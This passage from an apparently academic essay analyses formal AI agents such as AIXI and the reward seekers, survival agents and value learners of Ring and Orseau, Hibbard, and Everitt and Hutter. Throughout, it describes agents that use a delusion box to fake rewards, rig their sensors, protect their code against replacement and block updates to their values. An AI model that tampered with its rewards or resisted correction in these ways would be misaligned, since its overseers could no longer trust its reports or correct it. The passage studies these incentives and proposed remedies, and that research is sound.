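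The saving can be much larger. The best known exact simulations of general quantum systems on ordinary computers take about twice as long for each additional two-state particle, so a program would save about one bit for every such particle it leaves out. AIXItl penalizes slow programs more heavily, since it discards any program that exceeds its limit on running time, no matter how short the program's code is.

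These penalties do not remove every hidden thing from the agent's model. The four trains remain because they are quick to compute and the agent needs them to predict its percepts. A neighbour's anger would probably remain too, as a variable that helps predict whether she slams the door. Whether a program with such a variable models the feeling or only its effects is a question for the philosophy of mind.

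### The choice of universal machine

Even without a time penalty, the length of a program depends on the universal machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the example of a stream that starts with ten zeros. In an ordinary language, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones. In what Neth calls a "gruesome" language, the second program is shorter. One could also design a language that deletes everything out of the agent's reach by default, so that keeping the distant ship would take extra code.

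The usual reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data come in. One machine can run another's programs using a fixed-length translator, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any stream by at most a constant. Neth explains why the forecasts of any two Solomonoff priors therefore almost surely converge.

This reply works for forecasts of percepts, but not for choosing between programs that print the same percepts, because no data can separate them. If changing the machine shifts the difference in length between the two ship programs by 40 bits, odds of a million to one for the ship permanently become a million to one against it.

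For an agent that acts, the choice of universal machine can leave false beliefs uncorrected even when the agent could test them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI will very probably get zero reward forever if it ever departs from some chosen policy. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the policy's expected reward does not fall too close to zero. Because it never departs, it never discovers that the prediction was false.

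Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles and two possible actions. It is based on a machine whose programs each start with $m$ extra bits, one for each cycle. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action in that cycle for the other one. All combinations of bits have equal weight, so on average the agent's actions make no difference, and every policy counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since even its shortest program is more than $m$ bits long.

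Neth's dilemma adds a problem for agents we could build, because they can use only computable approximations of the Solomonoff prior. Putnam's argument shows that every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case the theorem that guarantees convergence no longer applies. At least one of them must also give nonzero probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

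Accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences would require assuming more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid. So defenders of the theory must choose between guaranteed convergence and a predictor that runs on a computer. Neth considers the reply that an agent could hold the uncomputable prior and use approximations only to calculate with it, but he doubts that a physical agent can hold such a prior. His argument doesn't rule out that two particular approximations might agree.

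### What is left of step 1

Suppose an agent with the speed prior is nearly certain that the distant ship no longer exists. It is probably mistaken, but only about the ship, because a program that deletes the ship still computes planets, neighbours and everything else that affects the agent's senses. So despite the dependence on the prior, step 1 is false of a universal predictor that has seen a long stream from a world with simple laws. Step 1 remains plausible for very short streams, and for streams with no hidden causes that would make the program shorter.

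The prior matters for the test with the trapped miner. An agent whose prior strongly penalises running time may leave him there even if its final goal is to save miners, because the programs it favours no longer contain him. The tester could mistake this for preference solipsism, when the cause is the agent's beliefs. It would be the opposite mistake to conclude that an agent cares about the miner because its predictor gives nearly all its weight to programs that contain him. AIXI can have such a predictor and still leaves him there.

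## Goals defined on the sensory stream, and the wish to survive

Step 3 of the argument, that the agent's goals concern only its percepts, is true of AIXI by design, whatever its hypotheses are about. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what agents with such goals would do if they could tamper with their own percepts, and what would change if their surroundings could also tamper with the agents themselves. They support their results, which they call "statements", with informal arguments, some only a few sentences long, so the results are not theorems.

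### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment and a delusion box, which lies between the inner environment and the agent. With each action, the agent sends an ordinary command, such as moving an arm, to the inner environment and a short program to the box. The inner environment then produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At the start, the program copies the observation unchanged. If the agent sends a program that ignores its input and always outputs a picture of a beach, it will see a beach even during an earthquake.

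The inner environment has no information about which program the agent has sent. The agent doesn't know beforehand that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to assign the box's existence whatever probability their argument requires. The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, including wireheading.

They compare four agents. Each has a universal predictor and picks the action with the highest expected utility, but the agents differ in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future.

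| Agent | Utility of a history | Weight on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | The reward in the latest percept, between 0 and 1 | Equal for a fixed number of cycles |
| Goal seeker | 1 when its observations first satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each cycle |
| Prediction seeker | 1 if it predicts the next percept correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for a fixed number of cycles |
| Knowledge seeker | Minus the total prior weight of the programs that still fit | All on one cycle, a fixed distance ahead |

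AIXI is a reward seeker that uses Solomonoff's prior.

### When the reward seeker uses the box

Let $P$ be the probability the reward seeker assigns to the box existing, and let $r$ be the average reward per cycle it expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. The reward seeker can send a program that replaces every reward with 1. It then gets 1 per cycle if the box exists and at least 0 if not, so trying the box is worth at least $P$ per cycle.

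Leaving the box alone is worth $r$ per cycle if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, which comes to at most $Pr+(1-P)$. Trying the box is therefore certain to be better once

$$P>Pr+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it once $P$ exceeds 2/3. For an agent that averages 0.9 without it, the threshold is about 0.91.

These thresholds are upper limits, because both estimates use the assumptions least favourable to trying the box: that the agent loses all its reward if an attempt fails, and that it would otherwise earn a perfect score in a world without a box. If the agent instead earns 0.5 per cycle whenever it doesn't tamper, whether or not there is a box, it will try the box once $P$ exceeds 1/2. If it also loses no reward when an attempt fails, any probability above zero is enough.

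Ring and Orseau compare the reward seeker to a drug user, except that the reward seeker can still reason and learn about the world. It only has to overwrite the reward and can leave the rest of the percept unchanged.

### Faking a goal or a forecast

The goal seeker's utility depends only on its observations. Suppose its goal is to see a finished bridge, that building one takes ten cycles, and that three faked images in a row would also satisfy the goal. Because the weight halves with each cycle, the real bridge is worth $2^{-10}$ and the fake is worth $2^{-3}$ if the box exists. The agent chooses the fake if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%.

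This argument works only because the utility function ignores the agent's actions. The history also records which program the agent sent to the box, so a designer could require the agent to see a finished bridge while the box is merely copying. Faked images would then be worthless to the agent. This utility function still depends only on the history, like that of the agent with the baby monitor. Ring and Orseau's argument therefore applies to goals defined on observations alone, not to every goal defined on histories.

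But a rule about one known box would not stop the agent from holding a painted bridge in front of its camera. To rule out all such tricks, the designer would have to define the goal in terms of the bridge itself, which the agent's model represents as a hidden state.

The prediction seeker also uses the box. Many programs contain a delusion box, and together they have more weight than the one true program. A predictor makes fewer mistakes before settling on a hypothesis with more weight, so the agent becomes convinced that it has a box before it learns how the rest of its world works. It then sets the box to output a sequence it can predict perfectly, such as endless zeros. Unlike the reward seeker, it has to replace the whole observation, so it blinds itself. The goal seeker also blinds itself while it uses the box to fake its goal.

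### Why the knowledge seeker leaves the box alone

The knowledge seeker gains utility by ruling out programs. The three programs in the earlier table have weights of 32, 8 and 1 (in units of 1/1024), for a total of 41. Suppose each models a world that contains a delusion box, and that A predicts a 0 from the inner environment while B and C predict a 1.

If the agent sets the box to print a 0 regardless of the real observation, all three programs correctly predict that it will see a 0, so the total weight stays at 41 and the agent learns nothing. If it looks at the real observation, it expects a 0 with probability 32/41, which would leave a weight of 32, and a 1 with probability 9/41, which would leave 9. The expected remaining weight is about 27. This agent gets more utility when less weight remains, so it looks at the real observation.

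Ring and Orseau make the same point in general terms. If the agent uses the box constantly, the remaining weight can never fall below the combined weight of all the programs that contain a box, whereas real observations can reduce it towards the weight of the true program alone. They conclude that the best possible knowledge seeker will not use the box consistently. Their argument applies only to an agent that already knows the true environment when it chooses its actions, and they only expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

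The knowledge seeker's utility is defined on the history, yet it keeps the agent interested in the world. The agent values percepts it can't predict. It can always predict a percept it wrote itself, so a surprise has to come from something it doesn't control.

In a world that involves chance, however, an agent that seeks unpredictable percepts may be content with something worthless, such as static on a television screen. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes an experiment called "Hooked on noise", in which agents explore a grid with a source of random percepts next to their starting point. Two agents that seek unpredictable percepts stop exploring and watch the noise incessantly. An agent that seeks information gain, meaning a change in the probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses, ignores the noise and explores normally.

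For example, each toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair is as unpredictable as it could be, but it doesn't change what the agent believes about anything else. Opening a door that hides one of two equally likely rooms has an equally unpredictable result, but the agent learns which hypothesis is true. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that the information-seeking agent learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. In practice, estimating information gain takes a lot of computation, and according to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) the standard methods are hard to scale up to visual settings such as Atari games and robotics.

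The knowledge seeker's curiosity still doesn't make it care about anyone. It won't free the trapped miner if no news of him can ever reach it, because freeing him would rule out no hypotheses. It won't leave a warning for whoever comes after it, because it would learn nothing from their reading the warning. It is interested in its teacher while she is hard to predict, and it might learn more by making her miserable than by helping her.

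The knowledge seeker is a preference solipsist by the definition used here, because its final goal is a state of its own knowledge. The delusion box is supposed to supply the best percepts an agent could receive, but no box can do that for a knowledge seeker, so it refuses the box. An agent's refusal therefore doesn't show that its preferences are non-solipsistic.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge seeker may be the best choice for an artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. That is a good reason to prefer it if its designers want only exploration, but it is a poor choice if they also want people to be safe, since its utility function does not penalize harmful experiments.

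### The survival agent

A reward seeker with a working delusion box can lose reward only if it loses the box or the ability to use it. Ring and Orseau therefore move the agent's code into the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it, while an infinitely fast computer outside runs whatever code is stored there. They also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in each cycle where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

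They argue that the best possible reward seeker makes exactly the same choices as the best possible survival agent under these conditions:

- The code in the environment can only be the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0.
- Everything that the inner environment sends, including the true reward, still reaches the reward seeker when it fakes its reward.
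- Both agents already know how the environment works, and they look equally far ahead.

Under these conditions, the two utility functions always give the same number. The reward seeker keeps the box set to 1 while its code is intact, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. If both agents look ten cycles ahead, each values a plan that keeps the code intact throughout at 10 and a plan that loses it after four cycles at 4.

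Ring and Orseau think that the result holds more widely, and that real reward seekers with access to a delusion box could, under reasonable circumstances, behave exactly like survival agents. This is plausible for any agent that must stay in control of the box to keep getting rewards. But if the simpleton set the box to 1 instead of 0, the reward seeker would expect full reward whether or not it lost its code. It would then have no reason to resist the loss, while the survival agent would resist as hard as before.

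Under this threat, the goal seeker may first look for a safe place to use the box, which might mean hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with whoever poses them. The prediction seeker faces a dilemma, because it must learn about dangers to live longer, but it makes prediction errors while learning. The knowledge seeker also protects its code, since a simpleton can't choose good experiments. But it doesn't become a survival agent, because keeping its code intact doesn't by itself give it anything new to learn.

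Even the survival agent can be too cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one cycle, then restores it, whenever the agent takes a certain action. After a while, the agent never tries that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless or even necessary.

### The anvil problem

These agents can look after their code because each percept includes a copy of it. AIXI receives no such copy, and its critics worry instead that it would not protect itself at all. Yudkowsky and Bensinger imagine AIXI, which cannot foresee its own end, dropping an anvil on its head to see what happens. This is known as the anvil problem.

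An AIXI specialist noted that AIXI's hypotheses include programs whose output stops, so the claim that AIXI cannot represent its own end is too strong. If these programs have enough weight when an anvil is about to fall on it, AIXI expects its percepts to stop.

Critics answer that programs that end the stream of percepts will have too little weight, because AIXI has never seen its percepts stop and a program needs extra code to stop them at a particular moment. This is true of a program that merely has a stop instruction added. But a program that models a world also needs a part like Hutter's $s$ to read off the percepts, for example from the voltages in the modelled camera's cable. Once the modelled anvil destroys the cable, that part has nothing to read, so the stream can end without an added stop instruction.

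Depending on how that part of the program works, it might then search for the cable forever and print nothing, or it might print zeros, as Hutter's program does. Neither version needs a special clause about anvils, though a program that kept printing pictures of an undamaged workshop probably would. So AIXI could come to expect the anvil to end its percepts, but there is no proof that it would, and the examples from Leike and Hutter suggest that whether it does may depend on the choice of universal machine.

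AIXI also doesn't have to understand death in order to avoid the anvil. It only has to expect less reward afterwards, and it doesn't have to be sure. Suppose that it expects a total reward of 100 if it leaves the anvil alone, and thinks there is a 1% chance that dropping it would end all reward. If dropping it would otherwise bring in an extra reward of $b$, the experiment is worth

$$0.99\,(100+b),$$

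which exceeds 100 only if $b$ is more than about 1.01. AIXI has no curiosity for its own sake. It explores only when it expects to earn more by doing so, and merely seeing what happens is not worth a 1% risk.

The danger is greatest early on, when AIXI has seen too little to suspect that anvils are harmful. It can't learn this by trying, because the first attempt would destroy it. Any agent that learns by trial and error has the same difficulty, including a small child, but pain and parents help protect the child. AIXI's designers could give it similar help, such as lowering its reward when something strikes its casing, or briefly disconnecting an arm so that it learns how damage affects its rewards.

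This kind of training would not give AIXI a complete understanding of itself. It can learn that a blow to the arm stops the arm from moving, but its formula assumes that it will keep choosing the best action whatever happens to its hardware. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which tries to predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its percepts. Few useful guarantees hold for those predictions, because the agent's class of hypotheses does not include the process that produces its actions.

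### Missing probability as a chance of death

If some of the programs that fit the history stop printing, the predictor's probabilities for the next bit add up to less than 1. Suppose that three programs fit the history so far. One has a posterior of 0.6 and prints a 1 next, another has 0.3 and prints a 0, and the last has 0.1 and never prints anything again. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.6 to a 1 and 0.3 to a 0, for a total of 0.9.

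A forecast whose probabilities can add up to less than 1 is called a semimeasure, and the missing part is the semimeasure loss. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

$$L(ha)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha),$$

where $\nu(e\mid ha)$ is the probability that the next percept is $e$.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying in that cycle. They define death as the agent seeing no more percepts and therefore taking no more actions.

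They prove that a reward maximiser treats such an end exactly as it would treat a state it can never leave and in which every reward is 0, because neither adds anything to its total reward. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although that number appears nowhere in its code.

Adding the same amount to every reward, or subtracting it, can change whether an agent chooses to live, because death is still worth 0. Normally such a change makes no difference to what a reinforcement learner does, because it changes the value of every option equally. Suppose that an agent can either live for ten more cycles with a reward of 0.3 in each, or take an action that ends its percepts at once. Living is worth 3 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −7 and dying is still worth 0, so it kills itself.

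Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death if no reward is negative and some other action is worth more than 0, and that it seeks death whenever it can if all rewards are negative. They tentatively propose using the second result as a safety device, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it was clever enough to find a way, before it could become a threat. They add that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

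AIXI has to estimate its chance of death from experience, but that experience is misleading. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that differ only in the risk of death in each cycle, which is 10% under one and zero under the other. Each cycle it survives multiplies the weight of the risky hypothesis by 0.9 relative to the safe one. After fifty cycles, the odds are almost 200 to 1 in favour of safety, even if the risk is real and AIXI has just been lucky. Only AIXI's death could count in favour of the risky hypothesis, and AIXI can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk shrinks to zero in the long run, whatever the true risk is.

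The proof covers only the actions that AIXI takes. In another example, AIXI stands near a cliff and can stay put, which is safe, or jump, which is certain death. It never jumps. Staying put is equally safe whether or not the jump is fatal, so AIXI learns nothing about the jump by surviving, and it keeps believing that jumping could kill it. This is reassuring about the anvil, provided that AIXI believes in the danger to begin with. If it starts out believing that jumping brings reward, what it sees while standing still may never change that belief.

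### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. A program can fail to print another percept because the modelled camera has been smashed, but it can also get stuck in a calculation that has nothing to do with the agent's safety. Both count as missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that one can just as well read the loss as the agent's ignorance of which percept the missing probability belongs to.

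In the example with three programs, the true probability of a 1 could then be anything from 0.6 to 0.7, depending on how much of the missing 0.1 belongs to it. An agent with a range of probabilities needs a rule for choosing between actions. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule, which values each policy at the lowest expected utility that the range allows. This lowest value is a Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1.

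If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings give the same values, because a pessimist assumes that every later reward will be 0, and a dead agent also gets 0 forever.

They can differ if every possible reward is above 0, as in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment. In each cycle the agent chooses action 1 or action 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. After action 2, however, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment stops before it pays out. A reward in cycle $t$ counts with the weight $2^{-t}$, so that earlier rewards matter more. Always choosing action 1 is worth

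$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1.$$

An agent that always chooses action 2 gets a reward of 2 in cycle $t$ only if the environment is still running, which has a probability of $2^{-t}$. If stopping means death, this policy is worth

$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\dots\right)=\tfrac23.$$

So the agent chooses the safe policy, although it has no preference for being alive. The dangerous policy yields twice as much per cycle, but on average it ends too soon to make up for the risk.

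Wyeth and Hutter note that the pessimistic rule gives the perilous policy a higher value than 2/3, because the lowest possible reward here is 1, not 0. The agent assumes that it will get at least 1 in every cycle after the environment stops sending input, which adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3. A common alternative is to ignore the programs that stop and scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The agent then expects a reward of 2 in every cycle.

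| Reading of the missing probability | Safe policy | Perilous policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the pessimistic rule | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignored, with the rest scaled up | 1 | 2 |

An agent that reads the loss as death chooses the safe policy, and the other two choose the perilous one. If the environment goes silent because something has destroyed the agent, those two are making a fatal mistake. But the pessimistic rule removes the strange effect of shifting the rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward then lowers every policy's value by the same amount, so the agent doesn't become suicidal. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and they leave open which reading is best.

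### Survival as a means to reward

AIXI does not value survival for its own sake on any of these readings. A designer could make it do so, since Wyeth and Hutter allow utility functions that assign a value to histories that end, and such a function could count the cycles the agent lives through. This would add another self-regarding motive. An agent whose goal was to save miners would usually want to survive too, so that it could save more of them.

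AIXI values survival only when it has future rewards to gain. Suppose that it treats the missing probability as the probability of death, that all rewards in its life of $m$ cycles count equally, and that action 2 in the perilous environment gives a reward of 3 instead of 2. In the last cycle, the safe action is worth 1 and the risky one is worth half of 3, or 1.5, so AIXI takes the risky one. One cycle earlier, it plays safe, because playing safe and then taking the risky action is worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, while taking the risky action twice is worth half of 4.5, or 2.25. With more cycles left, it has more to lose by dying, so it plays safe in every cycle but the last.

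## Goals defined on the hidden states of the model

Most of Ring and Orseau's agents fake their percepts because their utility functions score percepts. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent should score its model of the world instead. He gave the example of his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He was confident that they were in the kitchen, and since he couldn't hear them, he took them to be resting. He wanted them to be happy and judged that they were from his beliefs about them, although he had inferred those beliefs from what he had seen and heard.

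A film on television would also change what he sees and hears, but he knows films are make-believe, so it wouldn't change what he believes about the dogs. Hibbard wanted artificial agents to treat fake percepts the same way.

His proposal is the main reply to step 2 of the argument, which limits goals to whatever the agent's hypotheses are about. According to step 1, those hypotheses are about percepts.

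### Model first, utility second

Hibbard's agent starts by fitting a model to its history. A model is a program $q$, possibly one that involves chance, and the agent picks the most probable one:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would produce the percepts in the history $h$, given the agent's actions, and $\rho(q)$ is the prior weight of $q$.

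The agent then uses this model to work out what may have happened out of sight. Let $z$ be one possible history of the model's hidden states, such as where the dogs were at each moment. The utility of $h$ is an average over these possibilities:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z),\qquad q=\lambda(h).$$

Suppose the house is silent, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 that the dogs are resting and 0.1 that they have escaped. If resting is worth 1 and escaping is worth 0, the utility is 0.9, although no percept shows a dog.

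The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned a model. The function therefore starts as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent must later match to something in its model.

In Hibbard's first toy world, the agent's utility depends on a bit it never sees. The world consists of three bits. At each tick, the second bit copies the first and the third copies the second. The first bit becomes 1 if the old second and third bits differed and 0 if they matched, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. The agent sees the first and third bits, and its utility is 1 whenever its output matches the second bit.

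The two visible bits usually repeat a cycle of seven pairs. Two bits have only four combinations, so something hidden must also determine which pair comes next. The agent can also override its sensors, and when it stops, the cycle has usually continued as it would have without the override. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 candidate sets of simple rules for three bits, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

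The override is a delusion box. Hibbard proves that an agent with the right model will not use it, because doing so would make the agent lose track of the bit it is trying to match. He argues less formally that the agent will learn the right model. Still, at least on paper, his design gives the agent a goal about something it infers but never receives as a percept, which is strong evidence against step 2.

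### Helping a friend or playing a recording

An agent that watches a friend on a screen could either help her or play a recording in which she looks happy. If it helps, she will be well with probability 0.8, and an accurate sensor will show how she is. If it plays the recording, the screen will always show her as well, but she will actually be well with probability 0.3.

| Action | Chance that the screen shows her well | Chance that she is well |
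|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Play the recording | 1 | 0.3 |

An agent whose utility depends on what the screen shows plays the recording, which scores 1, rather than helping the friend, which scores 0.8. If its utility depends instead on the friend's hidden state, helping still scores 0.8 but the recording scores 0.3, so the agent helps her.

We can check this with Hibbard's formula. After the agent helps, the screen shows whether she is well, so the utility is 1 if she looks well and 0 if she doesn't, which averages 0.8. After the agent starts the recording, she looks well, but the agent knows that the picture comes from the recording. Its probability that she is well therefore stays at 0.3, so the same picture has a utility of 0.3 instead of 1.

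This utility function takes only the history as input, as the baby-monitor agent's does. But this agent treats the history as evidence about the friend, and how much it learns from a picture of the friend looking happy depends on how it got the picture.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) converts a designer's utility function on the states of the world in the same way, but averages with the environment's true probabilities. A real agent has only its own model, so if that model is wrong about what helps the friend, the agent may harm her by mistake.

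The history has to include the agent's actions. Suppose that the agent's utility function has no access to them, and treats helping and playing the recording as equally likely whenever the friend looks well. The probability that she is well is then

$$\frac{0.8+0.3}{0.8+1}\approx 0.61.$$

Playing the recording guarantees a utility of 0.61. Helping yields 0.61 only 80% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.49. So the agent plays the recording, even though its utility function is an estimate of the friend's hidden state. Hibbard makes a similar point about his toy world, where a utility function without access to the agent's actions couldn't take into account that the agent had blocked its own view.

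### Why faking evidence gains nothing

Let $s$ be a state of the world, such as the friend being well. After the history $h$ and the action $a$, the agent will receive some percept $e$ and revise its probability for $s$. The average of its revised probabilities is

$$\sum_e P(e\mid ha)\,P(s\mid hae)=\sum_e P(s,e\mid ha)=P(s\mid ha).$$

The first equality is the definition of conditional probability, and the second sums over all the percepts that could accompany $s$. So once the agent has chosen an action, it expects its later probability for $s$ to equal its present one. Individual percepts may raise or lower the probability, but these changes average to zero.

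The agent can therefore expect to become more confident that the friend is well only by choosing an action that makes her more likely to be well, not by choosing what to look at or faking what it sees. The same is true of expected utility, because the utility of a history is a weighted sum of such probabilities.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with the example of checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change my belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Self-delusion would be like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of my eyes.

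The proof requires that the agent know its own action and use the same probabilities to forecast percepts as it later uses to interpret them.

The proof shows only that fake evidence doesn't raise the agent's expected utility, but it can also lower it when the agent still has decisions to make. Suppose that after helping, the agent can call a doctor, which reduces utility by 0.2 and cures the friend half the time if she is still ill. If the agent can see her, it calls the doctor only when she is still ill, and its expected utility is 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.86. If it has covered the screen with the recording, calling the doctor would add 0.1 on average and subtract 0.2, so it doesn't call and its expected utility stays at 0.8.

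In Hibbard's second toy world, a switch keeps its position for four ticks and then lands in a random one, and the agent tries to predict its position at each tick. If the agent watches the switch, it is right on three ticks out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. With the delusion box on, it is right only half the time. But Hibbard notes that an agent that has fully learned a world without chance doesn't need to keep watching, so it would lose nothing by using the box. He supports his proposal with these two examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

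An agent might also try to change its goal to one that the recording satisfies. Hibbard proves that a utility maximiser won't rewrite its own utility function if it makes such changes only for a strict improvement, its discounting is constant, and the environment can't read or alter its program. The agent judges the change by its present goal, under which a future self that plays recordings scores 0.3.

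### When the agent uses only its most probable model

Read literally, Hibbard's 2012 formula fits a new model to each possible future history and takes the utility from that model alone, even if other models are nearly as good. This is a weakness because an agent can then gain by seeking evidence that favours a model that gives higher utility.

Suppose two models fit the agent's history. In "Recovered", which has probability 0.4, the friend is already well. In "Ill", which has probability 0.6, she is still ill. The agent has time for one action. It can help the friend, which cures her half the time if she is ill but gives the agent no new information. Or it can order an unreliable medical test that clears everyone who is well but also 60% of those who are ill.

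An agent that averages over both models chooses to help, because it expects the friend to be well with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 if it helps and 0.4 if it orders the test.

By contrast, an agent that uses only the most probable model orders the test, although the test does nothing for the friend. If the agent helps, it gets no news, so Ill remains the most probable model and the utility is 0.5. If it orders the test, the chance of a clear result is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. A clear result reduces the weight of Ill from 0.6 to 0.36, just below Recovered's 0.4, so Recovered becomes the most probable model and the utility is 1. Ordering the test therefore has an expected utility of 0.76, compared with 0.5 for helping.

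After a clear result, the probability that the friend is well is only about 0.53, but the agent rounds it up to 1. The proof about expected evidence applies to probabilities, so it doesn't hold for the rounded values. Changing how the agent forecasts doesn't fix this by itself. If it forecasts the test result from the Ill model alone, the test is worth 0.6, which is still more than helping is worth.

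*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) uses a utility function with two arguments, $u(h_m,h)$. The agent fits a model to $h_m$, its history up to the present, and uses that model both to forecast and to evaluate each possible future history $h$. In the example, it keeps using the Ill model whatever the test might show. The test is worth 0 and helping is worth 0.5, so the agent helps. This fixes the fault within any single decision, because the agent again uses the same probabilities to forecast and to interpret.

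A drawback of this repair is that the agent ignores Recovered, even though it has a 40% chance of being true. If helping meant giving up something worth 0.4, this agent would still help, because it expects to gain 0.5. An agent that averaged over both models would expect to gain only 0.3, so it would not help. The two-argument agent also places no value on an accurate test because, according to its model, the friend is certainly ill.

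The agent must also refit its model as it learns more, and Hibbard admits that these updates can conflict with its present utility function. If the agent is sure the friend is ill but expects a misleading test result to persuade its future self to stop helping her, it has a reason to prevent the update. Hibbard connects this to Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which sets out when agents that learn their values face this kind of problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

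Averaging over all the models, as AIXI does when it forecasts, would avoid both the rounding and the overconfidence, but nobody can compute that average exactly. Hibbard chose a single model partly because it makes the utility function computable, as long as the models are simple enough and the agent searches only approximately for the best one.

### Hidden states that include the agent's own sensors

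The screen, the camera and the reward circuit are parts of the world, so an agent's model can represent them as hidden states too. Defining utility on hidden states may therefore still produce an agent that deceives itself.

In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a state of the world consists of an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a function $d$ that describes how the agent's sensors change its reward. The agent's utility is $d(u')$, where $u'$ is the reward that the inner state should produce. This utility is a function of the state of the world, but if the agent rigs its sensors so that $d$ turns every reward into 1, it gets full utility even when it has lost the game.

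This agent isn't mistaken about anything. The proof about expected evidence still applies to it, and rigging the sensors does bring about the state it wants. It is a preference solipsist, and so is an agent whose goal is for the screen to show a friend who is well. That second agent would play the recording even if it knew about the screen only by inference.

Everitt and Hutter prove that the incentive disappears if utility depends only on the inner state. If the state of the sensors can change utility by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, the agent's expected utility stays within $\varepsilon$ of what the inner state alone would give it. If the friend's health counts for 99% of utility and the picture on the screen for 1%, helping is worth 0.8 and playing the recording about 0.31, so the agent helps. But doing both is worth 0.802, so the agent would also play the recording if it had no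 further use for the screen.

### Learning what to value

Everitt and Hutter also point out that it is hard to write a utility function by hand for a goal as vague as making humans happy. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed that the agent should learn its utility function from experience instead. LessWrong's *Value Learning* describes his design as comparable to AIXI, except that it considers all possible utility functions and weights them by their probabilities. The value of an action is

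$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $U$ is a possible utility function. The agent judges each future history $h$ by the probabilities that it would give to the utility functions if that future came about.

A forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, illustrates this with a drone that delivers your sandwich. Its correct goal depends on whether you are at home or at work. Suppose it thinks you are at work with probability 0.7. If it flies straight there, it has a 70% chance of success. If it can check where you are first, it will always succeed, so it has a reason to find out which goal is correct.

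The rule can also reward an agent for manipulating what it learns. In an example by Everitt and Hutter, a chess agent is unsure what its designers want. Losing is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, while a neutral result is worth 0 either way. Losing is worth −1/3 on average, so the agent should prefer the neutral result.

But the agent could lose on purpose and rig its reward sensor to show 1. If it would then treat the reward as genuine, it would conclude that its designers wanted it to lose and that it had achieved a utility of 1, so it chooses to lose and rig the sensor.

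The agent's probability that losing is good rises from 1/3 to 1, and the agent can foresee this. The proof about expected evidence would rule out a foreseeable rise if the agent used the same probabilities to forecast the reward and to interpret it. But the agent forecasts the reward knowing that it will have rigged the sensor, and interprets the reward as if nobody had touched the sensor.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions for which both sets of probabilities give the same forecast of the reward. They prove that this removes the incentive to tamper with the sensor. In their experiment, an ordinary reward learner always chose a state with a faked reward of 3, the highest possible. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with genuine rewards. Their analysis covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

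They also considered giving the agent a correct account of how its sensors might distort the reward, so that it would learn nothing from a rigged reward. They think this would probably solve the problem, but fear that in most settings designers couldn't specify such an account.
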